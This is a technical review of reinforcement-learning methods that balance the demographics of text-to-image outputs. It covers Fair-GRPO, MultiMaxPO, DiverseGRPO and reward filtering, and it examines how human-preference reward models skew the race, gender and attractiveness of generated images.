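Two methods from 2026 give each image in a batch its own credit, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave all 16 images the same score. Fair-GRPO, which Chen and colleagues published with the HoloFair benchmark, counts how many images show each group and rewards the images that show a rare group. MultiMaxPO, by Onoda and colleagues, credits an image for what the set would lose without it. When Onoda and colleagues compared the two credit rules, theirs produced a far better racial balance across a large pool of images, but the images for most individual prompts were still skewed.

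### Counting the images in each group

Fair-GRPO generates $N = 20$ images for a prompt and uses attribute classifiers to label the gender, age and race of the person in each. If $N_k$ of the images show group $k$, each of those images gets the reward

$$r_k = \log\frac{N - N_k}{N_k}$$

Suppose the batch has 16 images of men and 4 of women. Each image of a man gets log(4/16), or −1.39, and each image of a woman gets log(16/4), or +1.39. With ten of each, every image gets zero, and if women become the majority, the signs switch.

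With more than two groups, the formula no longer gives zero at balance. If each of five racial groups has four images, every image gets log(16/4), or 1.39. Fair-GRPO therefore subtracts the average of $r_k$ over the groups and clips the result to between −5 and 5. It then adds each image's rewards for gender, age and race with equal weights. To get the advantage, it compares this sum with a running average for the prompt. The rest is GRPO with a KL penalty.

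If a group is missing from the batch, the formula would divide by zero, so it needs a tiny constant added to both counts. The table below shows an invented batch of 20 with a constant of 0.000001, the value Onoda and colleagues use in their version. For simplicity, the advantages are calculated from this batch alone, not from a running average.

| Group | Images | $r_k$ | After centring and clipping | Advantage |
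|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14 | −0.85 | −5.00 | −0.64 |
| Others | 3 | 1.73 | −2.83 | 1.19 |
| Asian | 2 | 2.20 | −2.37 | 1.59 |
| Indian | 1 | 2.94 | −1.62 | 2.22 |
| Black | 0 | 16.81 | 5.00 | none |

Images of Black people would earn the highest reward, but the batch contains none. The update makes images of white people less likely and images of the three other groups present more likely, and nothing in it steers the model towards Black people. This is common for rare groups, since a group that makes up 1% of generated images is missing from about 82% of batches of 20.

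### Fair-GRPO's results

Chen and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on six consumer graphics cards, using 10,000 prompts. They tested the models on HoloFair. Its index, MGBI, combines the balance on neutral prompts with nearly the worst balance across nine loaded words, such as "aggressive".

| Measure | SD 1.5 before | SD 1.5 after | SD 3.5 Medium before | SD 3.5 Medium after |
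|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGBI | 0.655 | 0.788 | 0.521 | 0.677 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.671 | 0.859 | 0.732 | 0.822 |
| Nearly worst word | 0.640 | 0.723 | 0.371 | 0.558 |
| CLIP-Score (match with prompt) | 0.2197 | 0.2237 | 0.2288 | 0.2317 |
| PickScore (human preference) | 0.2079 | 0.2071 | 0.2122 | 0.2118 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.79 | 5.76 | 5.79 | 5.76 |
| FID (distance from real photos) | 165.4 | 134.5 | 143.3 | 135.1 |

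In their ICML summary, Chen and colleagues describe this as improving fairness by up to 30%, which is the relative increase in MGBI on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

On neutral prompts, the older model improved most on race, where normalised entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.90. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium already generated men and women almost equally often on these prompts, and it improved most on age, where entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.62.

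The results for the loaded words are less consistent. Judging by the entropies, the rarer gender's share on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from about 0.5% to 9% for "aggressive", but fell from about 27% to 21% for "professional" and from about 8% to 5.5% for "successful". Age balance also worsened for "professional" and "successful". The combined score for "successful" fell from 0.53 to 0.46, taking it from third-lowest of the nine words to lowest. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a batch for "professional" that has almost equal numbers of men and women, which is not typical of the full results for that word.

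It is also unclear how far the training had to generalise to these words. Chen and colleagues describe the training prompts as neutral in most of the paper, but say in the appendix that these prompts contain trigger words, worded differently from those in the test. If the prompts were neutral, the improvement for "aggressive" carried over from ordinary portraits, which would be more impressive.

The quality scores changed little, apart from FID, which measures how far the generated images as a whole are from a collection of real photographs. A lower FID usually means more realistic images, but these photographs came mostly from face collections that Chen and colleagues had selected for demographic balance. A more balanced set of generated faces could therefore get a better FID without looking more realistic.

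Chen and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with one reward at a time:

| Rewards used | MGBI | CLIP-Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.521 | 0.2288 |
| Gender | 0.630 | 0.2253 |
| Age | 0.581 | 0.2305 |
| Race | 0.591 | 0.2310 |
| All three | 0.677 | 0.2317 |

The gender reward alone produced 70% of the full gain. This makes sense because the original model's two lowest-scoring words, "aggressive" and "intelligent", had extreme gender skews, and the index depends heavily on the lowest scores.

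Chen and colleagues write that fairness training consistently improves the match between image and prompt, with the CLIP-Score rising from 0.2122 to 0.2317. But the original model's CLIP-Score is 0.2288 in both of their tables, and 0.2122 is its PickScore, so the increase is 0.003, not 0.02. The gender reward by itself lowered the CLIP-Score. They also give the loss in aesthetic score as 0.0019, while the figures in their table differ by about 0.03. These differences are small, but they weaken the claim that fairness training improves quality.

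A more serious weakness is that the same classifier, SpaFreq, supplied both the reward and the test labels. To check for reward over-optimisation, Chen and colleagues plotted the reward against MGBI during training and found that both rose steadily. But both would also rise if the generator had learned to exploit SpaFreq's mistakes, and their test doesn't include a second classifier.

### Rewarding a set for its best image of each group

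MultiMaxPO starts from a score for a whole set of $k$ images. For each group $d$, the attribute classifier gives every image $x$ a score $r_d(x)$ between 0 and 1. The method takes the highest score in the set for each group, then adds these up:

$$G(S) = \sum_d \max_{x \in S} r_d(x)$$

The best score for each racial group has to be picked before the scores are summed. An image's scores for the five groups are probabilities that add up to 1, so summing them first and then taking the best image would give every set a score of 1.

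If the classifier is always certain, $G$ is simply the number of groups that appear in the set. Let $q_d$ be the probability that an image shows group $d$. The chance that none of $k$ independent images shows it is $(1-q_d)^k$, so the expected number of groups in the set is

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_d \left[1 - (1-q_d)^k\right]$$

If a generator draws five groups at rates of 70%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%, a set of five images includes 2.27 of the groups on average. The average would be 3.36 if it drew all five equally often, and 1 if it drew only one group.

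The derivative with respect to $q_d$ is $k(1-q_d)^{k-1}$, which is largest for the rarest groups. In the example, an extra percentage point for one of the 5% groups adds about 0.041 to the expected number of groups. Taking that point from the 70% group lowers the expected number by only 0.0004, because a set of five will almost certainly include that group. Whenever two groups have different shares, moving some of the share from the larger to the smaller raises the expected number. Equal shares are therefore the only optimum for any $k$ above 1.

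The idea comes from research on exploration. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for its best result in several tries when the reward for each action is uncertain. The agent then learns to vary its actions without a separate bonus for variety. MultiMaxPO is the special case in which the uncertainty is about which group counts. It is as if a client ordered five portraits, then picked one racial group at random and kept the best portrait of that group. Since the artist doesn't know which group the client will pick, it is safest to draw a different one each time.

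### What the set would lose without an image

A method still has to convert the set's score into a separate credit for each image. The simplest rule is to remove an image and measure how far the best score for each group falls. The invented set below uses three groups.

| Image | White | Black | Asian | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.90** | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
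| 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | **0.20** | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.55 | **0.30** | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Without image 4, the best score for "Black" would fall from 0.30 to 0.10, so image 4 gets a credit of 0.20. Image 1 has the highest score in the table, 0.90, but gets a credit of only 0.10 because image 2 is nearly as good an example of a white person. Image 2 gets no credit because removing it would not lower the best score for any group.

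Fair-GRPO's rule would label the people in all four images white and give the images the same reward, so the model would not learn from the batch how to change the racial mix of its images. The person in image 4 is probably white but looks more like a Black person than the others do. MultiMaxPO makes images like image 4 more likely, which can gradually lead the model to generate people whom the classifier labels as Black.

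In the main experiments, Onoda and colleagues generate 16 images per prompt but score them in sets of five. An image's credit for a group is the average best score over the sets that contain the image, minus the average over the sets that don't. If the classifier is certain, an image that is the only one of its group gets a credit of 1. Each image gets 0.67 if the group has two images, 0.26 if it has four and 0.02 if it has eight.

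This formula comes from a paper on language models, *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026), which modifies an earlier rule. That rule credited each answer with its average improvement over the best of the others. An improvement can't be negative, so training made every sampled answer more likely to some extent, which added noise. The new formula subtracts the average credit of the other answers. It leaves the answer being scored out of the comparisons used to calculate those credits, because they would otherwise depend on that answer and bias the update. The credits in each batch then add up to zero. In training a small Llama model on mathematics, this reduced the variance of the gradient by 77% on average.

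MultiMaxPO then divides each group's credits by their standard deviation before adding them up, so that a group with uniformly low scores counts as much as the others. With only two groups, this step can remove the training signal. If a classifier gave every image a probability of either 0 or 1 of showing a woman, the rescaled credits for men and women would cancel exactly in any batch with at least two of each. Training on gender alone therefore depends largely on the images with probabilities in between.

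### Comparing the two credit rules

Onoda and colleagues tested MultiMaxPO first on colours, which need no learned classifier, and then on people. For the colour test, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with seven rewards calculated from the pixels, such as "red", "cool" and "dark grey". The best score for each colour among 12 images, averaged over colours and prompts, rose from 0.236 to 0.370. When the reward treated each image separately, this average fell slightly, to 0.227.

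For race, they used 1,080 neutral prompts that began with "a photo of the face of a person" and then described a style, setting and expression. CLIP supplied the scores. They trained the same model three times with each credit rule, using the same prompts, number of images and other settings. Each run took about 19 to 23 GPU-hours on H100 processors. They tested the models on 200 occupations that were not in the training prompts, with 16 images for each occupation.

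Their version of count credit follows Fair-GRPO's formula but uses CLIP's labels instead of SpaFreq's, and it standardises rewards within each batch. The experiment therefore compares the credit rules, not the complete methods as published. The table shows Fairness Scores measured with FairFace, a classifier not used in training.

| Credit rule | SD 3.5 Medium, race | SD 3.5 Medium, race and gender | FLUX.1-dev, race | FLUX.1-dev, race and gender |
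|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.494 | 0.530 | 0.387 | 0.416 |
| Each image separately | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.364 | 0.356 |
| Count | 0.561 | 0.592 | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 0.746 | 0.581 | 0.523 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a race score of 0.494 means about 40% of the images would have to show a different group for the groups to have equal shares. Count credit reduced this to 35%, and MultiMaxPO to 18%. The score from the other evaluator not used in training, a vision-language model, also showed a large improvement, from 0.286 to 0.644 with MultiMaxPO and to 0.385 with count credit. PickScore and the match with the prompt rose slightly.

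Part of the gain could have come from ambiguous faces, which the evaluators often label differently. To check this, Onoda and colleagues recalculated the score using only the images that all three evaluators labelled the same way. The score still rose from 0.284 to 0.695, while count credit reached 0.404. The evaluators also agreed more often after training.

The gains on FLUX.1-dev were smaller and varied more between runs. Onoda and colleagues used 32 images per training step for this model instead of 256, so it was trained on an eighth as many batches. They didn't test whether longer training would close the gap.

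FairFace's labels also show which groups gained. These are the shares from one run of each method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Group | Original model | Count credit | MultiMaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57% | 48% | 27% |
| Latino | 24% | 26% | 31% |
| Asian | 10% | 12% | 19% |
| Indian | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| Black | 3% | 7% | 8% |

MultiMaxPO halved the share of white people in the generated images, but mostly Asian, Indian and Latino people took their place. Black people are still the smallest group, at less than half of an equal share, and their share was almost as high with count credit.

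### Why counting does worse

Onoda and colleagues suggest that count credit falls short because it reduces each image to its most likely label and gives no credit for a missing group. To test this, they replaced the counts with sums of CLIP's probabilities. In single runs, FairFace's score was 0.557 with these sums and 0.578 with ordinary counts, so reducing each image to one label doesn't by itself explain the shortfall.

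Another variant credited each image for raising the estimated probability that a group appears at least once. This is close to MultiMaxPO's goal, but it reached only 0.576, compared with 0.773 for MultiMaxPO, probably because weak evidence adds up. If each of 16 images has a 20% probability of showing a Latino person, the estimated chance that at least one does is 97%, so another such image receives almost no credit. MultiMaxPO uses the best single score, which is still only 0.2, so it continues to reward a clearer example.

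Set size also matters. For race, FairFace's score rose from 0.517 with single images to 0.683 with sets of three and 0.773 with sets of five, then fell to 0.759 with sets of 13. CLIP's score kept rising, from 0.664 with sets of five to 0.703 with sets of 13. Since CLIP supplied the reward, this divergence looks like mild over-optimisation. Onoda and colleagues therefore set $k$ to the number of groups, the smallest set size that can include every group, instead of choosing the value with the highest reward.

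Removing the KL penalty made little difference, raising the score from 0.773 to 0.792 and leaving PickScore at 0.793. With a fixed bonus, by contrast, the penalty's weight determines the final mix.

### Most batches are still incomplete

A user who asks for an engineer sees the images for that one prompt, not a pool of 3,200 images from 200 occupations. MultiMaxPO improved much less when each prompt's images were measured separately. The table below shows the results for race on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, again with FairFace's labels. The last row shows what a balanced generator would produce.

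| Credit rule | Fairness Score, pooled | Batches of 16 with all five groups | Average number of groups per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.494 | 9% | 3.3 |
| Each image separately | 0.521 | 16% | 3.5 |
| Count | 0.561 | 17% | 3.6 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 19% | 3.7 |
| Balanced generator | 1 | 86% | 4.9 |

MultiMaxPO's objective rewards sets that contain many groups, but it is only slightly ahead of count credit on this measure. If the model's pooled shares after training held for every occupation, about 65% of batches would contain all five groups. The actual figure is 19%, so individual occupations are still much more skewed than the pool, and their skews partly cancel out when pooled.

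Some occupations did become well balanced. Of the 16 ecologists the original model generated, 13 were white, 2 were Latino and 1 was Asian. After training, the model generated 4 white, 3 Black, 4 Asian, 2 Indian and 3 Latino ecologists. Onoda and colleagues show batches like this one, but fewer than one batch in five contains all the groups.

The wording of the prompt matters as well. The main test used prompts such as "a photo of the face of an ecologist, a person", which closely resemble the training prompts. Onoda and colleagues also tried three other wordings, with a single run of each method:

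| Prompt | Original model | Count credit | MultiMaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a professional headshot of a …" | 0.332 | 0.366 | 0.448 |
| "a portrait of a …" | 0.458 | 0.514 | 0.571 |
| "a candid photo of a … at work" | 0.558 | 0.585 | 0.667 |

MultiMaxPO still did best, but it raised the score by only about 0.11 on each, compared with 0.28 in the main test. With "a professional headshot", the trained model was less balanced than the original model had been with the main wording. A developer whose users write varied prompts should expect a gain closer to 0.11, unless the training prompts are more varied too.

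### Rewarding combinations of race and gender

Fair-GRPO computes separate rewards for race and gender. If a batch is balanced on each, both rewards are zero for every image, even if the batch contains no Black men. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose extending the reward to combinations of attributes.

Onoda and colleagues trained both credit rules on the ten combinations of five races and two genders. They scored an image for a combination by multiplying CLIP's probabilities for that race and that gender. For example, an image with probabilities of 0.7 for "Black" and 0.9 for "woman" scores 0.63 for "Black woman". On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, MultiMaxPO raised the Fairness Score for the ten combinations from 0.530 to 0.746.

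The rarest combination appeared in 24% of batches after this training, up from 13.5% for the original model. But the average number of combinations in a batch rose only from 4.5 to 4.6. Count credit did slightly better, at 4.7. A balanced generator would average about 8.1.

The number of combinations grows quickly as a developer adds attributes. Adding three age groups would bring it to 30. If the set size $k$ still equalled the number of combinations, each prompt would need at least 31 images, because Takashiro's credit formula requires more than $k$ images.

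An earlier method, presented by Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, avoids scoring each combination separately. It finds the group whose share of the generated images differs most from its share of a reference collection, then trains the model to reduce that difference. The developer can limit the search to simple groups, such as those that depend on only one or two attributes. The method sends the gradient back through the classifier instead of using a policy gradient.

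Training only on the current worst group didn't work well, because the model could lose its progress on gender balance when training switched to race. Jung and colleagues therefore store recent images and previously worst groups, and reduce the differences for all of these groups at once. For seven occupations, the average worst difference across gender, age and race fell from 1.89 to 0.25, while the match between image and prompt fell only from 0.31 to 0.30. As with Fair-GRPO, these numbers don't show whether a different classifier would measure the same improvement.

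### When training prompts have the opposite skew

Training on neutral prompts about "a person" didn't improve FLUX.1-dev's gender balance on occupations. The original model drew mostly women for the training prompts but mostly men for the occupations, so a reward that pushed it towards drawing men in training could not help on occupations. With MultiMaxPO, the FairFace gender score barely changed, from 0.705 to 0.701, and men still made up 65% of the images. With count credit, men's share rose to 71%.

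In one run with MultiMaxPO, the share of training prompts whose 16 images included both genders rose from 48% to 62%. But the model seems to have learned to draw more men, rather than more of whichever gender was rarer for each prompt.

Onoda and colleagues then trained on 1,000 prompts about 200 other occupations. This raised the gender score on the test occupations to 0.795 with MultiMaxPO and 0.762 with count credit. The difference between the two rules was too small to be clear when measured with CLIP or the vision-language model. Count credit produced both genders for 61% of prompts, compared with 56% for MultiMaxPO and 52% for the original model.

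On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, gender was nearly balanced across the test occupations before training, and training on the neutral prompts made it less balanced. The score fell from 0.823 to 0.808 with MultiMaxPO and to 0.600 with count credit. Opposite skews in the two sets of prompts could explain this too, though Onoda and colleagues showed them only for FLUX.1-dev. Either way, a developer should check the direction of the skew on the prompts that users will write before choosing the training prompts.

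Both methods also require a fixed list of groups and a classifier for each group. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) avoids the list by clustering the images in a batch and giving a bonus to those in rare clusters. This increases variety in general, but a rare cluster may just as well contain side views of elephants as people from an underrepresented group.

MultiMaxPO can build on an image that only faintly resembles a missing group, but the model must occasionally draw such images. Onoda and colleagues note that their method can change how often existing kinds of images appear but can't create kinds the original model never produces. If pretraining left a group out entirely, the model would first have to learn from new images how to draw it.

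## Do rewards for human preference make the bias worse?

Rewards for human preference can make the bias worse, and which groups lose out depends on the reward. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that most open models on LMArena, a popular leaderboard, have had some form of preference training. Preference rewards score some groups of people higher than others, and GRPO can make a model's output less varied even when the reward treats every group alike.

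### Where the bias in a preference score comes from

A preference score starts with people comparing generated images. Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, comes from anonymous users of a web app who typed prompts and clicked on the picture they preferred. For HPDv2, the dataset behind version 2.0 of the Human Preference Score (HPS), annotators ranked pictures from ten generators. ImageReward's annotators rated each picture for its match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking them. A network then learns to give every image a score $s$, usually by fitting

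$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Even a slight bias among the raters affects the score. If they pick a picture of a man over an equally good picture of a woman 55% of the time, the best fit is a score gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. At the optimum, fine-tuning with this score and a KL penalty of weight 0.1 multiplies the ratio of men to women by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, which turns an even split into 88:12.

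Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, looked for rater bias in pairs where one image showed a man and the other a woman. In HPDv2, raters chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they chose the woman more often for 11 of 18, which could easily be chance. Images of white people received 43% of the preferences in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, but generators draw white people so often that these figures alone don't prove the raters favoured such images.

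The images that people choose between are also skewed, because they come from generators trained on web data. If nearly every well-drawn surgeon in the dataset is a man, the reward model can learn to score images of male surgeons higher.

PickScore and HPS both start out as CLIP, so they can inherit its associations, but preference training can override these. Cai and colleagues used the image generator FLUX to make 100 pictures for each of many prompts, such as "An East Asian woman is baking cookies", and scored them against the same text with "person" in place of "woman". CLIP scored women higher than men by 0.07 standard deviations on average. HPSv2.0 scored men higher by 0.60, so its strong bias towards men came from preference training. PickScore and HPSv2.1, which were trained on other data, scored women slightly higher.

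Raters also favor attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces presented as AI-generated, though two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real one. The effect was weaker when the instructions asked about image quality instead of aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced those ratings.

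The scores reflect the same taste. Mannering and colleagues took 100 photographs of faces and edited 40 attributes one at a time, producing 16,000 images. "Attractive" was the attribute that correlated most strongly with PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and two other preference scores, but it wasn't among CLIP's top five. For ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the least weight on personal taste, the correlation was only 0.30. "Young" came second for PickScore, at 0.56.

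### How race and gender change the score

A team at Princeton and Harvard audited six scores in *Bias at the End of the Score*: PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP, a predictor of aesthetic quality, and VQAScore, which is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the text. They used three collections of matched images, which vary the race and gender of the people shown but otherwise keep the face or scene the same. The matches aren't perfect, since earrings, facial hair or small background details sometimes change too.

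For each score, collection and prompt, the team fitted a regression:

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \text{error}$$

Here $\beta_2$ is the score gap between women and men, and $\beta_3$ captures gaps that appear only for particular combinations. All three coefficients should be close to zero if a score measures only image quality, but the gaps were statistically significant for many prompts, and the largest were for occupations. In the collection of plain faces, on average 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps were occupations. The gaps were smaller in pictures with uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because the scores could depend on these details as well as the face.

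The scores generally favoured women for jobs that mostly women do in the US, and men for jobs that mostly men do. The only exceptions were a substantial number of mostly female jobs for which the scores still favoured men. Training a generator on such a score would therefore push it towards the occupational stereotypes that a fairness reward is meant to remove.

The team also ranked the racial groups within each matched set. HPS and ImageReward generally put white people first and Asian people last, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", so an association between white faces and praise doesn't explain their rankings. VQAScore did show that association, ranking white people above Black people for positive words and below them for negative ones.

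HPS's ranking of racial groups seems to depend on the test images. In Cai and colleagues' test with FLUX pictures of everyday activities, HPSv2.0 gave white people the lowest scores of seven groups, although the differences were small. The two studies used different pictures, prompts and racial categories, so neither result is enough to predict how HPS would rank people in a given generator's output.

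### What happens when the score steers the image

The Princeton and Harvard team next used the scores to change images. They did not fine-tune any model. They used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts the starting noise of one image, with the prompt unchanged. Each step moves the noise $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the reward:

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \eta\,\nabla_\varepsilon\big[K(\varepsilon) + \lambda R(G(\varepsilon, c), c)\big]$$

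$G$ is the generator, $c$ is the prompt, $R$ is the score, $\lambda$ is its weight, and $K$ keeps the noise close to the kind the generator expects. The team ran 100 steps on three generators that produce an image in a single denoising step, so calculating the gradient takes little compute.

The researchers needed starting images of people from every group to measure changes in race, but neutral prompts rarely produce that range. So they searched for noise that produced, for example, an image of an Asian woman when the prompt mentioned only a doctor, and then optimised that noise for each score.

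With ImageReward, 76% of the images that didn't initially show a white person ended up showing one. The figure was 89% with HPS and 36% with CLIP. For images that initially showed Black people, it was above 80% with both ImageReward and HPS. Images that initially showed white people overwhelmingly continued to do so. More than 39% of images of women became images of men with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP.

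Part of this change could be a return to the generator's usual output. The search had found unusual noise that made the generator draw someone it would rarely draw for that prompt, so any large change to the noise might bring back the usual white doctor. But when the team reversed the optimisation to lower the score, people who weren't white mostly stayed that way, and with HPS and ImageReward more images came to show Black people. A return to the usual output wouldn't by itself produce this difference, so the scores must account for much of the change. CLIP supplied the race labels and also guided the search for starting noise, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the change.

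The other test checked whether optimisation made images more sexualised. The prompts named a gender, and often a race and an everyday activity, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. A classifier flagged sexual or otherwise unsafe images before and after optimisation. PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Optimising for general appeal could therefore produce images of women with less clothing, even when the prompt only asked for a woman holding a book.

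These experiments show which way a score pushes images, but not how far fine-tuning on that score would shift a model. ReNO optimises each image separately, while fine-tuning changes shared weights and often includes a KL penalty.

### Does training have the same effect?

In the Pinterest experiments, Zhang and colleagues had already found that training on ImageReward alone worsened the skew in skin tone. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 using HPSv2.1 as the reward, and a small face generator using PickScore, by backpropagating through the score. Over three passes through the training data, the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female.

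Cai and colleagues ran the most direct comparison by training the same video generator with different rewards. They again backpropagated through the reward score instead of using a policy gradient. Each test prompt named one of seven ethnic groups and one of 42 activities but no gender, and three vision-language models labelled the resulting videos. The table shows their bias scores converted into the share of videos showing men.

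| Reward used in training | Score gap, men minus women | Videos showing men |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Custom reward favouring men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Custom reward favouring women | −0.74 | 65% |

Every reward moved the model toward the kind of images it scored higher. Preference training made the male skew worse with HPSv2.0 and much milder with HPSv2.1 and PickScore, which happened to score images of women higher.

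The strength of a reward's gender preference is a poor guide to how much training shifts the share of men and women. HPSv2.1 favours women only slightly, yet it reduced the share of men more than a reward built to favour women strongly. This may be because scores on FLUX's still images don't carry over to video frames, or because training changed the gender mix for other reasons. Combining rewards can also change the outcome. T2V-Turbo, a released video model trained with HPSv2.1 and two other reward models, shows men in 92% of videos, up from 88% in the model it started from.

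Cai and colleagues write that HPSv2.1 improved the balance for white and Black people, but their numbers don't support this. They measure how far each group's share lies above or below an equal share, and the published figures only add up if the equal share is recalculated for each model from the groups that appear in its videos. When a group disappears, the equal share rises, and white people look less overrepresented. Converted back into counts, the 420 videos for prompts about "a person" look like this:

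| Reward | White | Middle Eastern | East Asian | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 374 | 34 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| HPSv2.0 | 364 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HPSv2.1 | 390 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PickScore | 371 | 36 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

White people appeared in 87–93% of the videos, whichever reward the team used. The original model drew a few Black and East Asian people, but with either version of HPS it drew none. No model drew anyone labelled Indian or Southeast Asian. The ethnicity labels are less reliable than the gender labels, with a correlation with human judgement of 0.73 compared with 0.89.

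Preference training also made the people in the videos more consistent, so the skewed output looked more polished. The gender label stayed the same across all sampled frames in 88.5% of videos before training and in 98.3% after training with HPSv2.0.

### How GRPO loses variety under a neutral reward

A reward doesn't have to favour a group for that group to disappear. Suppose a model's images for a prompt fall into several kinds, which could be demographic groups or camera angles. If kind $k$ has a share $w_k$ and an average reward $\bar r_k$, *DiverseGRPO* describes the effect of training as

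$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j\,\bar r_j\Big)$$

Kinds of images with above-average rewards become more common, and the rest become rarer until only the kind with the highest average reward is left. If all the average rewards are equal, the term in brackets is zero and nothing changes. The equation explains how a biased reward makes groups disappear, but it leaves out the effects of random sampling.

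GRPO learns only from the images the model generates, and many batches contain nobody from a rare group. In those batches, every image that the update makes more likely shows someone else. When the group does appear, often in a single image, that image may score above or below the mean by chance. The gains and losses cancel on average, but a run of bad luck can make the group so rare that it hardly appears again, and then almost nothing in training can bring it back. This is equivalent to genetic drift in small populations.

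Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, analysed the update itself. Each step moves the model towards a target distribution proportional to

$$p_{\text{old}}(x)\,e^{A(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model before the update and $A$ the advantage. Kinds of image that the model didn't sample have no advantage and drop out of the estimated target. The update also minimises a form of KL divergence that allows a model to cover one peak of the target well and ignore others. Repeating this many times concentrates the output in a small region.

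Researchers who train language models often counter such a loss with a bonus for entropy, the unpredictability of the model's next choice. Tan and colleagues show that this can't work for flow-matching models with the standard sampler. Each denoising step adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size, so its entropy is

$$H = \frac{d}{2}\log\left(2\pi e\,\sigma^2\,\Delta t\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image, $\sigma$ the noise level and $\Delta t$ the step size. None of these depends on the network's weights. Training can make the predicted means for different starting noises converge on the same face while the entropy stays exactly the same.

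During training with Flow-GRPO, the entropy and the variance of the compressed images stayed nearly constant, but variance fell in the features that a reward model extracts from the finished pictures. Portraits came to have similar faces, poses and backgrounds. A learned reward such as PickScore also scores some kinds of picture higher than others, so a loss of variety when training on it can come from those scores as well as from sampling.

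Tan and colleagues propose measuring entropy in those features instead and adding it to the reward. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, this gave more variety at the same level of quality. But the features come from networks such as PickScore's encoder, CLIP or DINO, and a wider spread of features could reflect different backgrounds as easily as different people.

### Rewarding rare kinds of image

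*DiverseGRPO* changes both the reward and the penalty. To favour images in small clusters, it adds a bonus to each image's preference score. The bonus is $\sqrt{N/n_k}$, where $N$ is the number of images for the prompt and $n_k$ is the size of the image's cluster. If 24 images form clusters of 20 and 4, each image in the larger cluster gets a bonus of 1.10 and each image in the smaller one gets 2.45, before applying a weight of 0.7.

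The first denoising steps fix the layout and much of a person's appearance, and the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the variety between images. Flow-GRPO's KL penalty is weakest during the early steps because it divides the change in the model's prediction by the variance of the added noise, which is largest at the start. *DiverseGRPO* drops the division and applies the penalty only to the first four steps.

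In tests with two generators and two preference rewards, *DiverseGRPO*'s images for the same prompt differed from one another by 14–19% more than Flow-GRPO's, at about the same quality. The comparison used Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, the version that loses variety fastest. Variety still fell during training with *DiverseGRPO*, but more slowly.

Other methods target narrower losses of diversity. The GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues describes DisCo, which penalises similar faces within a picture of several people and raised the proportion of distinct faces from under 50% to 98.6%. This doesn't ensure demographic balance either, because distinct faces can all belong to the same group.

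### Taking demographics out of the reward

Another remedy is to clean the preference reward itself. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* (2026) does this for rewards based on CLIP, which turn an image into a list of features and compute the score from them. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained once on labelled images, finds the direction $u$ in which the features differ between groups. The method then removes the part of each image's features $f$ that lies along it:

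$$f' = f - (u \cdot f)\,u$$

where $u$ has length 1. In an invented example with two features, gender and sharpness, a man's portrait has the values (0.3, 0.8) and a woman's has (−0.3, 0.8). If the score is 0.1 times the first feature plus the second, the man gets 0.83 and the woman 0.77. After the projection, the first feature is zero for both, and so both get 0.80.

The filter works with both GRPO and DPO, and training needs no demographic labels once the probe is ready. In experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the filter restored most of the race and gender entropy that preference training had removed, while preserving image quality and fidelity to the prompt. After a linear projection, the reward could still respond to hairstyles, make-up or clothes associated with a group, or to combinations of features that a linear probe misses.

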